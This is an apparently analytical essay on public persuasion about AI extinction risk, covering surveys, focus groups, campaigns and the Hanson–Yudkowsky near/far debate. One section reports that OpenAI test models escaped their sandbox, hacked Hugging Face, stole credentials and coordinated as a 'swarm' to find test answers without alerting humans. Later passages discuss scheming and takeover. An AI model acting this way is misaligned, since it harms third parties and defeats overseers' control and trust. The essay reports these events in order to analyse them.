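The last row reflects only two people who changed their minds. All the groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why newcomers moved more. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who had just learned a lot may have decided that they had known little before.

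After the event, 96% also agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, up from 93% beforehand. That is a difference of two people, so it is very little evidence of the talk's effect. The share who *strongly* agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Their average estimate beforehand was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%, though their question didn't assume that companies go unimpeded. The results therefore can't be generalized to the public, and they can't show whether the blunt title puts people off, because anyone it put off didn't attend. Some people answered only one of the surveys, including 40 who answered only the first. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to skip the second, the average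 change is too high.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from the argument, because there was no control group. Kestin and Soares could have asked a similar audience the same questions before and after a talk on another subject, or randomly assigned half the audience to answer only before the talk and half only after. The second design would have removed any effect of answering twice, but not the pressure to agree with a speaker who is still in the room. Chance alone is unlikely to explain 29 rises and 6 falls, and the Zurich experiments had already found, with a control group, that headlines about extinction raise concern about it. So the talk probably persuaded some people, but the 6-point change is not a reliable measure of how much.

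It is also unknown whether the change lasted. In the three-country experiment on jobs, the effect disappeared within about two months. An hour of discussion may have a longer-lasting effect than a paragraph, but someone would have to question the audience again to find out.

### A paragraph at a time

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace, 2024) reports a survey that Grace and Nathan Young ran to test the effect of a short text. They asked about 500 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each of them one argument, and asked again. The initial estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. After seeing the argument, 20% of respondents gave a higher probability, 15% a lower one and 65% the same. The arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points.

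Even this small change is hard to interpret. Some people answered with a slider, which makes it difficult to give the same number twice, so part of the change was noise. Grace and Young also included a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production, which they introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. Two of the ten genuine arguments did worse than the dummy at raising estimates.

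Grace published the results for each argument on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, and they are awkward for advocates. The three arguments that did best were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand. One of them, "human non-alignment", is that people who agree about what is good today might, with far more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the obvious reply that this applies to anything that makes people more powerful. The arguments about AI as a rival species or a competent agent with bad goals came next, though they are much closer to the book's case. This fits the Quinnipiac poll, in which more people were worried about humans misusing AI than about AI acting by itself.

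An appeal to expert opinion, which advocates use constantly, did worst of all. The text mentioned experts who gave extinction a chance such as 5%. Many participants had already given a higher number, so they may have found the experts reassuring. Advocates who quote experts should therefore check what the audience already believes. Citing Yudkowsky's higher estimate instead of a typical researcher's might have the opposite effect.

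Grace's first, much smaller survey listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who took it, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. At Harvard, Kestin raised objections aloud and estimates still went up. The audiences were very different, but Soares could also answer each objection, while Grace's participants read the counterarguments with no reply. A reader of Grace's post suggested adding replies to see whether the effect would disappear. If it did, advocates would have less reason to fear a debate, where they can reply, than a hostile article.

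### The "Doomsday" reading

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as "the model thinks", changes readers' opinions, and found little or no effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet with seven or eight pages of excerpts from three articles: the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton's warnings after leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

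The participants were Americans with no background in computer science. Hou and colleagues tested them on each article and kept the 97 who had understood enough. The table shows their average ratings on five-point scales and how the ratings changed in the four groups that read neutral explanations of AI.

| Rating | Before "Doomsday" | After "Doomsday" | Change | Change in the neutral groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
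| AI is good for society | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The packet clearly lowered people's trust in safety testing and their opinion of AI's effect on society. It did not change their expectations that AI would replace human workers.

The packet probably did make people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been, although the last row seems to show that it didn't, and Hou and colleagues call that result inconclusive. They asked different questions before and after. Beforehand, people judged fairly mild statements, such as that humans may come to rely too much on AI. Afterwards, they judged more extreme ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least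 among the "Doomsday" readers. Since all the groups started at about the same level and people were randomly assigned their reading, the smaller drop was probably due to the packet.

This experiment avoids the main weaknesses of the Harvard study because participants didn't choose whether to read the frightening text and there were comparison groups. But participants were paid to finish reading, while ordinary readers can stop. None of the questions was about extinction. The packet also mixed catastrophe with nearer dangers such as false information and blackmail, so the blackmail story alone may explain much of the effect.

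### "Everyone" and "almost everyone"

MIRI emphasizes the word "everyone" in its message. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a 2019 paper by the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, suggests that the word adds less than a philosopher might expect. In their experiments, they asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. People ranked the last as the worst. But when asked which difference was greater, most chose the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead. In the basic version, fewer than a quarter chose the difference between 80% and everyone dead.

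The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised a similar comparison, thought the final step, to extinction, was far greater because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would end any future humanity might have had. Most participants seem to have compared the number of deaths in each step, and 80% of people is far more than the remaining 20%.

Participants' answers changed when the immediate deaths were less prominent. Nearly half thought extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them, and about as many did when the victims were zebras. Asking people to consider the long-term consequences also raised the share. It rose most, to about three-quarters, when they were told that survivors would build a far better world than today's.

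People in this study took extinction more seriously, compared with a lesser catastrophe, when they thought about the distant future, although the usual advice is to bring a danger closer. An advocate who talks only about the listener's own family leaves out that future. This may not matter much, because the participants did think that extinction should be prevented, and a danger that might kill 80% of humanity would already justify almost anything MIRI asks for. It matters more when somebody has to choose between preventing extinction and preventing a smaller disaster that is more likely.

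### Changing a belief and winning a comparison

The message test measured which short messages people preferred, whereas the Harvard study and Grace's survey measured whether hearing an argument changed people's beliefs. A message about extinction can rank last in the first kind of study even if arguments about extinction persuade people in the second. Suppose an hour's talk raises a woman's estimate of the extinction risk from 10% to 25%. If her brother has just lost his job, she may still say that a message about jobs would be more likely to make her write to her representative.

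Participants in Grace's survey also rated how compelling they found each argument, and these ratings could differ widely from how much the argument raised their estimates of extinction risk. The irrelevant argument about music ranked third from the top for being compelling but third from the bottom for raising estimates. A campaigner who kept only the arguments people called compelling would have kept it. People may have meant that AI probably would contribute to music, which is true but has no bearing on extinction.

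The amount of time participants had also differed. Those in the message test saw a sentence or two on each theme, which is enough to recognise a worry about jobs but not to learn how a machine could come to kill everyone. Extinction is the theme that most needs an explanation, so a test of short messages puts it at a disadvantage. Advertisements and doorstep conversations do the same, so the message test is the better guide to those. The Harvard result is more relevant to a podcast, a lecture or a meeting with a legislator, where people have already agreed to listen.

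MIRI wants people to demand a halt, not just to believe the risk is real. None of these studies measured whether a plain warning makes people rank AI above the cost of living, or whether anyone acted on it. If *The Argument*'s poll is any guide, persuading more people that extinction is likely may only add to the number who believe it but vote on other issues.

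## A real incident in the focus groups and doorstep conversations of 2026

Until July 2026, advocates who warned that AI could escape human control had to rely on arguments, experts and stories. That month they gained a well-documented example, when several OpenAI models escaped the closed system where the company was testing them and broke into another company's computers. Focus groups that summer gave an early indication of how such an example can affect the way people respond to warnings of catastrophe.

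### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose AI had attacked it. The AI, working on its own, had got into part of the company's network, stolen credentials and reached some internal data. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure how well they could break into software. The test environment was meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and looked for the test answers at Hugging Face. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes Shea-Blymyer, who compared this to locking a student in a room with orders to show how bad a person can be, and coming back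 after the weekend to find the student gone.

OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Many copies of the models, known as agents, had been working on separate tasks, but they left messages for one another, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or "collective". Some wrote in their reasoning that the break-in was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), about 700 agents followed one leader into Hugging Face. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did. The break-in did not improve their scores, because many of the agents were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

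The incident is strong evidence that AI can escape an environment its developers thought secure and do things nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents started out trying to pass a test and OpenAI found that the safeguards it uses for ordinary customers could make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated, nevertheless wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) thought that incidents like this one called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

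### Two rounds of dial tests

Engagious held its focus groups on AI risk in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The participants were conservative and liberal men and women. They took a dial test, in which people listen to a script and turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Software combines the readings moment by moment, so researchers can see which sentences listeners liked or disliked. Consultants also use this method to learn which parts of an advertisement catch people's attention, as in Narrative Strategies' *Bridging the Ideological Divide*.

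In the first round, the script told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious gives no reason for the difference. An appeal to expert opinion had done worst in Grace's survey of about 500 Americans, so the argument itself may be part of the problem, along with conservatives' view of these three men.

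For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of what had happened at Hugging Face. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants in the first round had regarded catastrophic risks as conjecture, but those in the second did not dismiss them as fearmongering. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

Participants were reacting to an incomplete account of the incident. OpenAI had admitted its part a week before the first round. It presented a timeline at a security conference in early August, and Willison (2026) wrote about the presentation on his blog. But the report describing the swarm in detail came out six days after the last focus group. A script with those details might be more frightening, but it would also be harder to follow.

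The incident probably brought the danger closer by making loss of control seem more likely. It remained distant in other ways, since the victim was a software company that most participants had probably never heard of, and nothing in the story affected their jobs or families. In the focus groups, a true story about somebody else seems to have been enough to make the danger feel less theoretical, although The Argument (2026) had suggested that AI's dangers stay theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives.

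It is impossible to say how much the incident helped, because Engagious published no dial readings and did not say how many people took part. Focus groups are usually small, and a few confident talkers can sway the others. The two rounds also differed in other ways. Removing the executives could have helped with conservatives even if nothing had replaced them. Engagious also dropped the claim that AI is making people dumber, which had done badly because users didn't think it was making *them* dumber. The new claim, that AI is "dehumanizing", scored much better and may have made listeners more receptive before the script turned to catastrophe.

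A better test would assign people at random to scripts that differ only in whether they include the incident. It could also include the other side's reply that the models had been told to hack and were running without their normal safeguards. Engagious did test a script for AI's enthusiasts, but the weaknesses it describes were mostly promises about health, food and the economy that participants didn't believe. It doesn't report how persuasive the Hugging Face story was after a direct rebuttal.

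In YouGov's national polls, conservatives were no more concerned about extinction in September 2026 than in 2023, although the incident had been public for two months. This is compatible with the focus groups if most conservatives still hadn't heard about the incident or had only seen a headline. In that case, the incident helps advocates mainly where they can get people to sit and listen to an account of it.

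### From present harms to catastrophe

Engagious recommends telling the story in four stages, which it says appeal to men and women of both ideologies.

| Stage | What the speaker talks about |
|---|---|
| Current problems | Jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation, privacy |
| Emerging problems | The OpenAI models that escaped, hacked others and deceived |
| Future problems | People using AI to cause catastrophe or to control others; AI itself threatening humans |
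| Government action | Tests by the Department of Energy, incident reports, a "kill switch", stronger controls on chip exports, state laws if Congress does nothing, more say for citizens over data centres |

The first stage is meant to earn trust, because a speaker who begins with worries listeners already have seems less like a crank when extinction comes up. The second stage connects those worries with extinction. A chatbot that harms a teenager doesn't show that a machine could escape control, and listeners in the first round had only the word of three executives to connect the two.

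Before the research started, Engagious had already planned to begin with present harms, but it had not foreseen the need for a real example. It reports no test of a different order, so nobody knows whether beginning with present harms is necessary. A speaker with only a minute might do as well by starting with the Hugging Face incident.

The last stage names specific rules because conservatives, who mistrust bureaucracy, accepted those more readily than "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals doubted that the rules would work, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

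Participants backed the policies whether or not they feared catastrophe. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) likewise reports that in June, before the incident, 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch. The third stage may still be needed, because MIRI's case against mild messages applies to voters too. Someone who merely finds a kill switch sensible has little reason to object when Congress postpones it. But the focus groups did not measure whether fear of catastrophe made people hold their views more firmly.

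### Admitting that it sounds like science fiction

The second script also openly compared AI risk to science fiction and Hollywood. Participants took up the comparison, mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the script's comparison gave them a familiar reference point. The incident could also have prompted the participants' comparisons. Fortune (2026) reported that it sounded more like science fiction than a technical report. Under Hugging Face's announcement, one reader wrote "Literally the plot of terminator 2", which another corrected to *Terminator 3*.

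In these groups, participants heard the comparison with films alongside a real incident. The films gave them something to picture, and the incident gave them a reason to think it could happen. Viewers of *The Day After* had both in 1983. Admitting the resemblance to films first may also have made the speaker seem more honest and left sceptics with less to point out.

This is only a plausible reading. Engagious credits the incident with changing people's views and uses the admission only to explain why they mentioned so many films. Without the incident, the same admission might have confirmed that the whole idea came from Hollywood.

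### Talking to voters in Manhattan

One attempt to talk to voters about losing control of AI took place before the incident. In the spring of 2026, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored one of the first state laws on AI safety, was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. A volunteer with about 160 hours of canvassing experience since 2020 worked about five shifts for him and was surprised by how willing people were to discuss the danger.

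The volunteer talked to people who stopped to read a campaign flyer. They typically said that "we could lose control over it", and that AI companies don't understand how their own systems work and are in an arms race. A year earlier, the volunteer would have expected them to say that AI is a word predictor or a bubble. About 90% of the voters stayed for the whole conversation, which the volunteer had never seen with any other issue.

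The volunteer counted four to eight persuasive conversations an hour. A conversation counted as persuasive if the voter took a leaflet or gave a name and postcode, and the volunteer judged the voter at least 15% more likely to choose Bores. If this means 15 percentage points, that comes to 0.6 to 1.2 extra votes an hour. Another campaign volunteer estimated that a good canvasser gains about a third of a vote an hour and a less good one about a tenth. The Bores volunteer may have been unusually persuasive, or may have overestimated the effect on voters who were being polite. Nobody asked the voters afterwards. People who stop for a flyer are also more interested in politics than those who walk past.

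A reader of the volunteer's account raised a more basic objection, arguing that most people take "loss of control" to mean that large companies, employers and governments control AI and ordinary people don't. The reader compared the volunteer to UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers are concerned about "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships, when the astronomers are concerned about people believing in them. If the reader is right, the voters on the street were agreeing with a different claim from the one the volunteer meant. The Quinnipiac poll gives the objection some support, since more people in it feared humans using AI than AI acting alone.

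The volunteer answered that political allies don't need to share a belief. For example, UFO enthusiasts and astronomers can both want better telescopes. But the volunteer admitted that such an alliance could split if stopping AI became a serious option, because a full stop might now cause a recession, which would set people worried about their jobs against people worried about extinction.

It would be easy to test for the misunderstanding by asking voters what they think "losing control" means. *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI* comes close to such a test. Its interviewers questioned 101 people face to face in New York and New Jersey, about half by ringing doorbells and the rest mostly in parks. They first explained that some companies are trying to build AI "far smarter than any human at nearly everything". Almost everyone then worried that such AI could become too powerful for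 humans to control. The explanation makes it harder to misread the question as being about employers or landlords. Of the 96 people with an opinion on whether companies should build such AI, only two wanted development to go ahead under current rules or as fast as possible.

The same interviews show how easily people misunderstand a question. When asked about politicians who favoured "limits on developing more powerful AI", some seemed to remember only "more powerful AI", so people who hated AI would say they were much less likely to vote for such a politician. At least one person took "controls" on AI to mean that politicians would control the AI. The interviewer also had to choose an answer for people who never gave a clear one, and the interviewer's own hopes could have influenced that choice.

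### What the primary showed

Before the vote, NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026) treated the race as a test of how much AI mattered to voters. On 23 June, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote.

AI mattered to donors. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that groups in favour of AI safety rules, including one with money from Anthropic, spent $19 million to help Bores. A group with ties to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $8 million against him. In his victory speech, Lasher told both sides that he would not take his cues from them on "our kids, our jobs, our environment".

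The result is poor evidence about voters' views on AI, because Lasher promised much the same regulation as Bores and was expected to win. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had picked him as his successor, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave $10 million to support him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the day's primaries were far from silencing candidates who wanted safety rules.

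The primary does show that running on AI safety, with far more money than the other side of the AI dispute, was not enough for Bores to beat a well-connected rival who agreed with him on the issue. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the defeat a disappointment for the groups that had backed him. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that he was not convinced AI was a top priority for voters. In Blue Rose Research's polling, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. The volunteer may have been right that voters were happy to talk about AI, but those conversations may have won few votes.

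### Bernie Sanders and the odds of extinction

Few politicians mention extinction, and fewer give odds. Senator Bernie Sanders has given odds in interviews, using figures like 10% or 20%. These match the estimate of the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, which Common Dreams reports as a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades. When Sanders held an event with two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, one of the questions was whether Hinton was exaggerating, according to the transcript published by Pekingnology.

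Sanders also admits that the idea sounds like science fiction. Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI* reports that, after a symposium with Hinton, he said the "science fiction fear" of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous". On 3 September 2026 he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), this made him the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Such a drastic policy is easier to understand when the speaker has said how large he thinks the danger is.

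The odds themselves may not change many minds, because the median American in Rethink Priorities' survey already put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 15%, in the middle of Hinton's range. Hearing a senator talk about the risk could still matter to people who already believe in it but fear looking silly if they say so. But conservatives may discount what Sanders says because he is on the left. His event with the Chinese experts also drew a rebuke from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who shifted the argument from extinction to China by writing that the real threat was letting another country set the global standard for AI.

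### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings. In Coxon's case, people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him.

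Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's research vice-president, Aidan Clark, had asked whether things were moving too fast just hours before Coxon's posts.

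These warnings make extinction seem less remote because they give a date within most listeners' lifetimes and come from people describing their own work instead of a distant future. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. It reported that people outside the companies increasingly heard the warnings as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment.

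The figure was not new. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or a similar outcome. That survey drew less attention than Coxon, who appeared on ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) on 13 September and on PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) four days later. NPR reported a great many responses, including some from lawmakers of both parties.

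The warnings also drew on the summer's events. Marks cited AI models that had broken out of tests and hacked into real companies, and Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot. PBS News broadcast its interview on the day OpenAI announced six more cases of concerning or unexpected behaviour. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the attention was due to the speakers and how much to the incidents, which had made the speakers easier to believe.

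VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report critics' charge that the companies exaggerate how powerful AI is to raise their valuations and invite rules that favour them. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The charge fits executives better than it fits Coxon, who had given up his job and accused both former employers of acting irresponsibly. VandeHei and Allen had also talked to dozens of employees over several months and found them increasingly frightened in private. But sincere people can still be wrong, and VandeHei and Allen conceded that outsiders had no way to check such vague warnings.

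Conservatives in the first focus groups had not accepted the word of Musk, Altman and Amodei. They might trust an employee who resigns more than an executive who keeps building AI, but Engagious had finished its second round nearly three weeks before Coxon's posts, so neither round could test this.

Politicians had used the Hugging Face incident sooner. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft was dated 13 July, before either company had said anything in public. The incident gave the two congressmen a better argument for a bill they had already written. It also exposed a gap in the bill, because the models were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, and the bill requires companies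 to report serious incidents only when they happen outside structured testing.

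## The charge that advocates are the ones thinking in far mode

Robin Hanson, who popularised the distinction between near and far thinking, believes it counts against the advocates. He brought it into the debate about AI early on, and two of his posts on it date from November and December 2008, when he and Yudkowsky were arguing on their shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it. Hanson accepts that AI will one day be a large part of the world, but he doubts that people who expect it to cause a catastrophe have good grounds for their confidence.

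### Hanson's argument step by step

Hanson made his case in pieces over about fifteen years. Put together, it runs like this:

1. People who think about something abstractly overlook details, so they trust simple theories about it too much.
2. Nobody has seen the powerful AI of the future, so people think about it abstractly.
3. Fear fills the gaps in what they know.
4. A theory about distant things deserves trust only if it also works on near ones.
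5. The theory that an AI will suddenly escape control does badly on near cases, where innovation is mostly gradual.

Hanson concludes that most work on the danger should wait until there are concrete systems to study.

His evidence for overconfidence comes from psychology. His post *Far is Overconfident* describes six experiments on people's habit of thinking they understand a mechanism, such as a zip, until they have to explain it. Participants who had just described *why* they do everyday things, such as getting dressed, overestimated their understanding more than those who had described *how* they do them. Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope (2006), in *Predicting the Near and Distant Future*, similarly found that people were more confident in a theory's prediction about an experiment when the experiment was further off.

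Hanson applied this to AI in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. AI researchers who are asked when machines will match humans tend to say in 40 or 50 years. But when asked how far their own specialty has come in the past 20 years, they remember the obstacles that remain. Hanson calculated from answers to this second question that human-level AI was at least a century off. He compared the first question to asking people whether they will have a happy marriage, and the second to asking whether their present relationship will go well next week.

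Hanson argues that the less people know about future AI, the more they can imagine going wrong. *Robin Hanson asks "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?"* (2022) quotes him comparing worries about AI with worries about admitting too many immigrants or letting the young change inherited traditions. He thinks the underlying fear is of change in general. In *The Future Seems Shiny*, a 2010 post collected in *Our Thinking*, he argues that people thinking in far mode divide the future into a few sharply different groups that refuse to compromise, so a war between robots and humans seems natural to them.

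The rule about near cases comes from his post of 3 December 2008, *Test Near, Apply Far*. MinibearRex (2012) summarizes the post as advising readers to avoid abstractions that deal only with far things and to make sure that those they accept "pay their rent here, or at least nearby".

Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, published two days later, shows what such a test might look like. Suppose computer chips double in speed every 18 months, and the engineers who design them are programs running on those chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. Unless physical limits prevent it, the speed becomes infinite within three years.

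Yudkowsky called this set-up wholly unrealistic and used it only to illustrate a strong feedback loop. For a real case, he guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would cut their doubling time only from 18 months to about 17, and he concluded that chip-making was not a strong feedback loop. By Hanson's rule, people should distrust a theory of runaway improvement until someone finds a near case where it works.

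Hanson's own near cases include the best locomotives of each period, which improved mostly in small steps, and citations to scientific papers, of which a few famous works receive a fairly small share. If AI develops the same way, people will see problems on a small scale first, as they do with car crashes. Hanson says that engineers can analyse how a nuclear plant might fail because they have its design, whereas nobody in the year 1000 could have done useful work on nuclear war. He still favoured having some people, perhaps a hundred, think about AI in advance. He also accepts that people would have to prepare early if an AI could take over suddenly and without warning, but he thinks this unlikely.

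Econlib (2013) expressed surprise that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all, arguing that "observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination".

### Far thinking can also make people complacent

Hanson's argument has the same weakness as the far-mode explanation of public apathy. Both assume that distance makes people think abstractly, but in the large replications it hardly did. The experiments with zips and getting dressed avoid this problem because the researchers changed how abstractly people thought, not how distant the subject was. But those experiments can't show that distance makes advocates overconfident about AI. Hanson could drop distance from the argument and say that people lack details about future AI, which is true of sceptics as well as advocates.

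Hanson's own account of far thinking also predicts complacency. *The Future Seems Shiny* says that people feel weaker emotions about distant events, so even human extinction "may seem no big deal". *Overconfident Pessimism*, a LessWrong post, argues that people who know little about a technology should widen their estimates in both directions. It adds that a confident claim that AI will not arrive soon can feel like healthy doubt just because it is negative. Hanson's forecast of a century or more was such a claim. He based it on what researchers had seen up close, but he still had to assume that the next hundred years would resemble the previous twenty.

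In *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), Hanson complained that people who worry about AI had stopped engaging with him long ago. A reader quoted in *Linkpost* (2022) replied that Hanson doesn't engage with them either. As an example, the reader cited Hanson's argument, made in general terms, that coups already happen among humans, so people need a special reason to fear one by AI.

A more serious objection is that people can't safely wait to observe a danger that may kill them the first time it appears. Hanson accepts this logic, which is why he makes an exception for a sudden takeover. The dispute is therefore about how likely such a takeover is, and people can't safely wait to find that out either.

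### Hanson's points after the events of 2025 and 2026

Hanson's view that AI was far off has held up worst. In 2019 he said he would be very surprised if any researcher with broad experience of AI thought "we're almost there". By November 2026, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected AI to be worth more to a company than its human researchers by the end of 2027, and senior staff at AI companies were warning of extinction within a decade. They may be wrong, and they are not a random sample of researchers, but they work closely with the systems, and Hanson had recommended trusting people with that kind of experience.

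Hanson said in 2019 that it is always a good time to deal with problems already in front of people. His advice to wait for concrete systems now favours the work he once considered premature. After the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, investigators could read the messages that OpenAI's models had left. *AI as a psychosocial singularity* gives the example of the upheaval in cybersecurity caused by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which it says people can "really see happening right now".

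The break-in also supports Hanson on one point, since he had expected small failures to come before large ones. But it doesn't show that every dangerous failure will have a small version first. An AI that hides its intentions until it can win would be an exception.

In 2008 Yudkowsky could only imagine the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own progress, but there is now a concrete example to consider in near mode. The AI Futures Project's November estimate of that speed-up was a factor of 1.7. By comparison, cutting a doubling time from 18 months to 17 is a speed-up of about 1.06. A factor of 1.7 is too large to ignore, but it is an acceleration over months, not the overnight jump that Hanson doubted. Whether it will keep growing is still a matter of theory.

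Nothing in these two years tested whether an AI that had escaped human control would kill everyone, so Hanson's demand for near evidence still fully applies to that claim. His argument that human values have also changed enormously, and that people have never been able to control what their descendants will want, still applies too.

### Järviniemi's move from far to near

Olli Järviniemi was already worried about AI when he started designing tests for AI models. In *Near-mode thinking on AI* (August 2024), he recounts how working on the details of those tests changed his mind on four subjects.

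Järviniemi had been confident that AI would by default pretend to share its developers' goals until it could take over, which researchers call scheming. To design a test for this, he had to list what a model would need to do it. The model would have to know that people write its prompts, understand that it is in training and what the training rewards, reason about all this whatever task it was given, and never give itself away. He decided he had been overconfident. He still thought a superintelligence could do all of this easily, but he could not tell from this when to expect scheming or what to test for in the next model.

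Järviniemi's second change was in the opposite direction. A prediction market gave AI about a 25% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. He thought this was too high, but Google DeepMind came within a point of gold in 2024. He had assumed that the problems needed something like real intelligence, when he should have asked which methods DeepMind would try and how well they would work.

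Järviniemi also came to think that superhuman ability could look quite ordinary. He juggles, and he expects a superhuman juggling robot would just throw a few more balls a bit higher and more accurately. He also began to take seriously the idea that AI could do safety research, after sketching how a model might read papers, propose experiments, run them and write up the results.

So near thinking made Järviniemi less worried about scheming, more impressed by the pace of progress and more hopeful about safety research. This is evidence, though from only one person, against the idea that thinking concretely about AI always makes people more alarmed, or always makes them less alarmed. A change of mind also need not be an improvement. In the Olympiad case, which is the easiest to check, the details of one system were a poor guide to the next. Järviniemi was right that he had underestimated AI,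 but he had concluded from DeepMind's narrow, specialised system that such tasks don't require a much stronger general model. In July 2025, general language models reached the gold standard.

A reader quoted in the discussion of *Near-mode thinking on AI* objected that Järviniemi had become "too near", and that the larger risks would come from later models that understand their own situation. The models that broke into Hugging Face had part of what Järviniemi listed, since they had enough information about their test to look for the answers. But some of them wrote that the break-in was probably unauthorised, which a successful schemer would not do.

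### Carlsmith's argument about predictable alarm

Hanson would have people wait for evidence before they act. Carlsmith argues that if they can already tell what the evidence will probably be and how they will react to it, they should adjust their beliefs now.

He gives an example from 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Someone is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be frighteningly capable. This person thinks from a distance that such a model would make catastrophe only somewhat more likely, but would be much more alarmed when face to face with it. The table shows the probability of catastrophe in each case.

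| | If GPT-6 is frightening (80%) | If it isn't (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged from a distance | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Judged as the person will later react | 50% | 10% | 42% |

If the person trusts the later reaction, today's estimate should be the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each is: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the AI arrives, and he realised he would be far more frightened than that when facing such a machine. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

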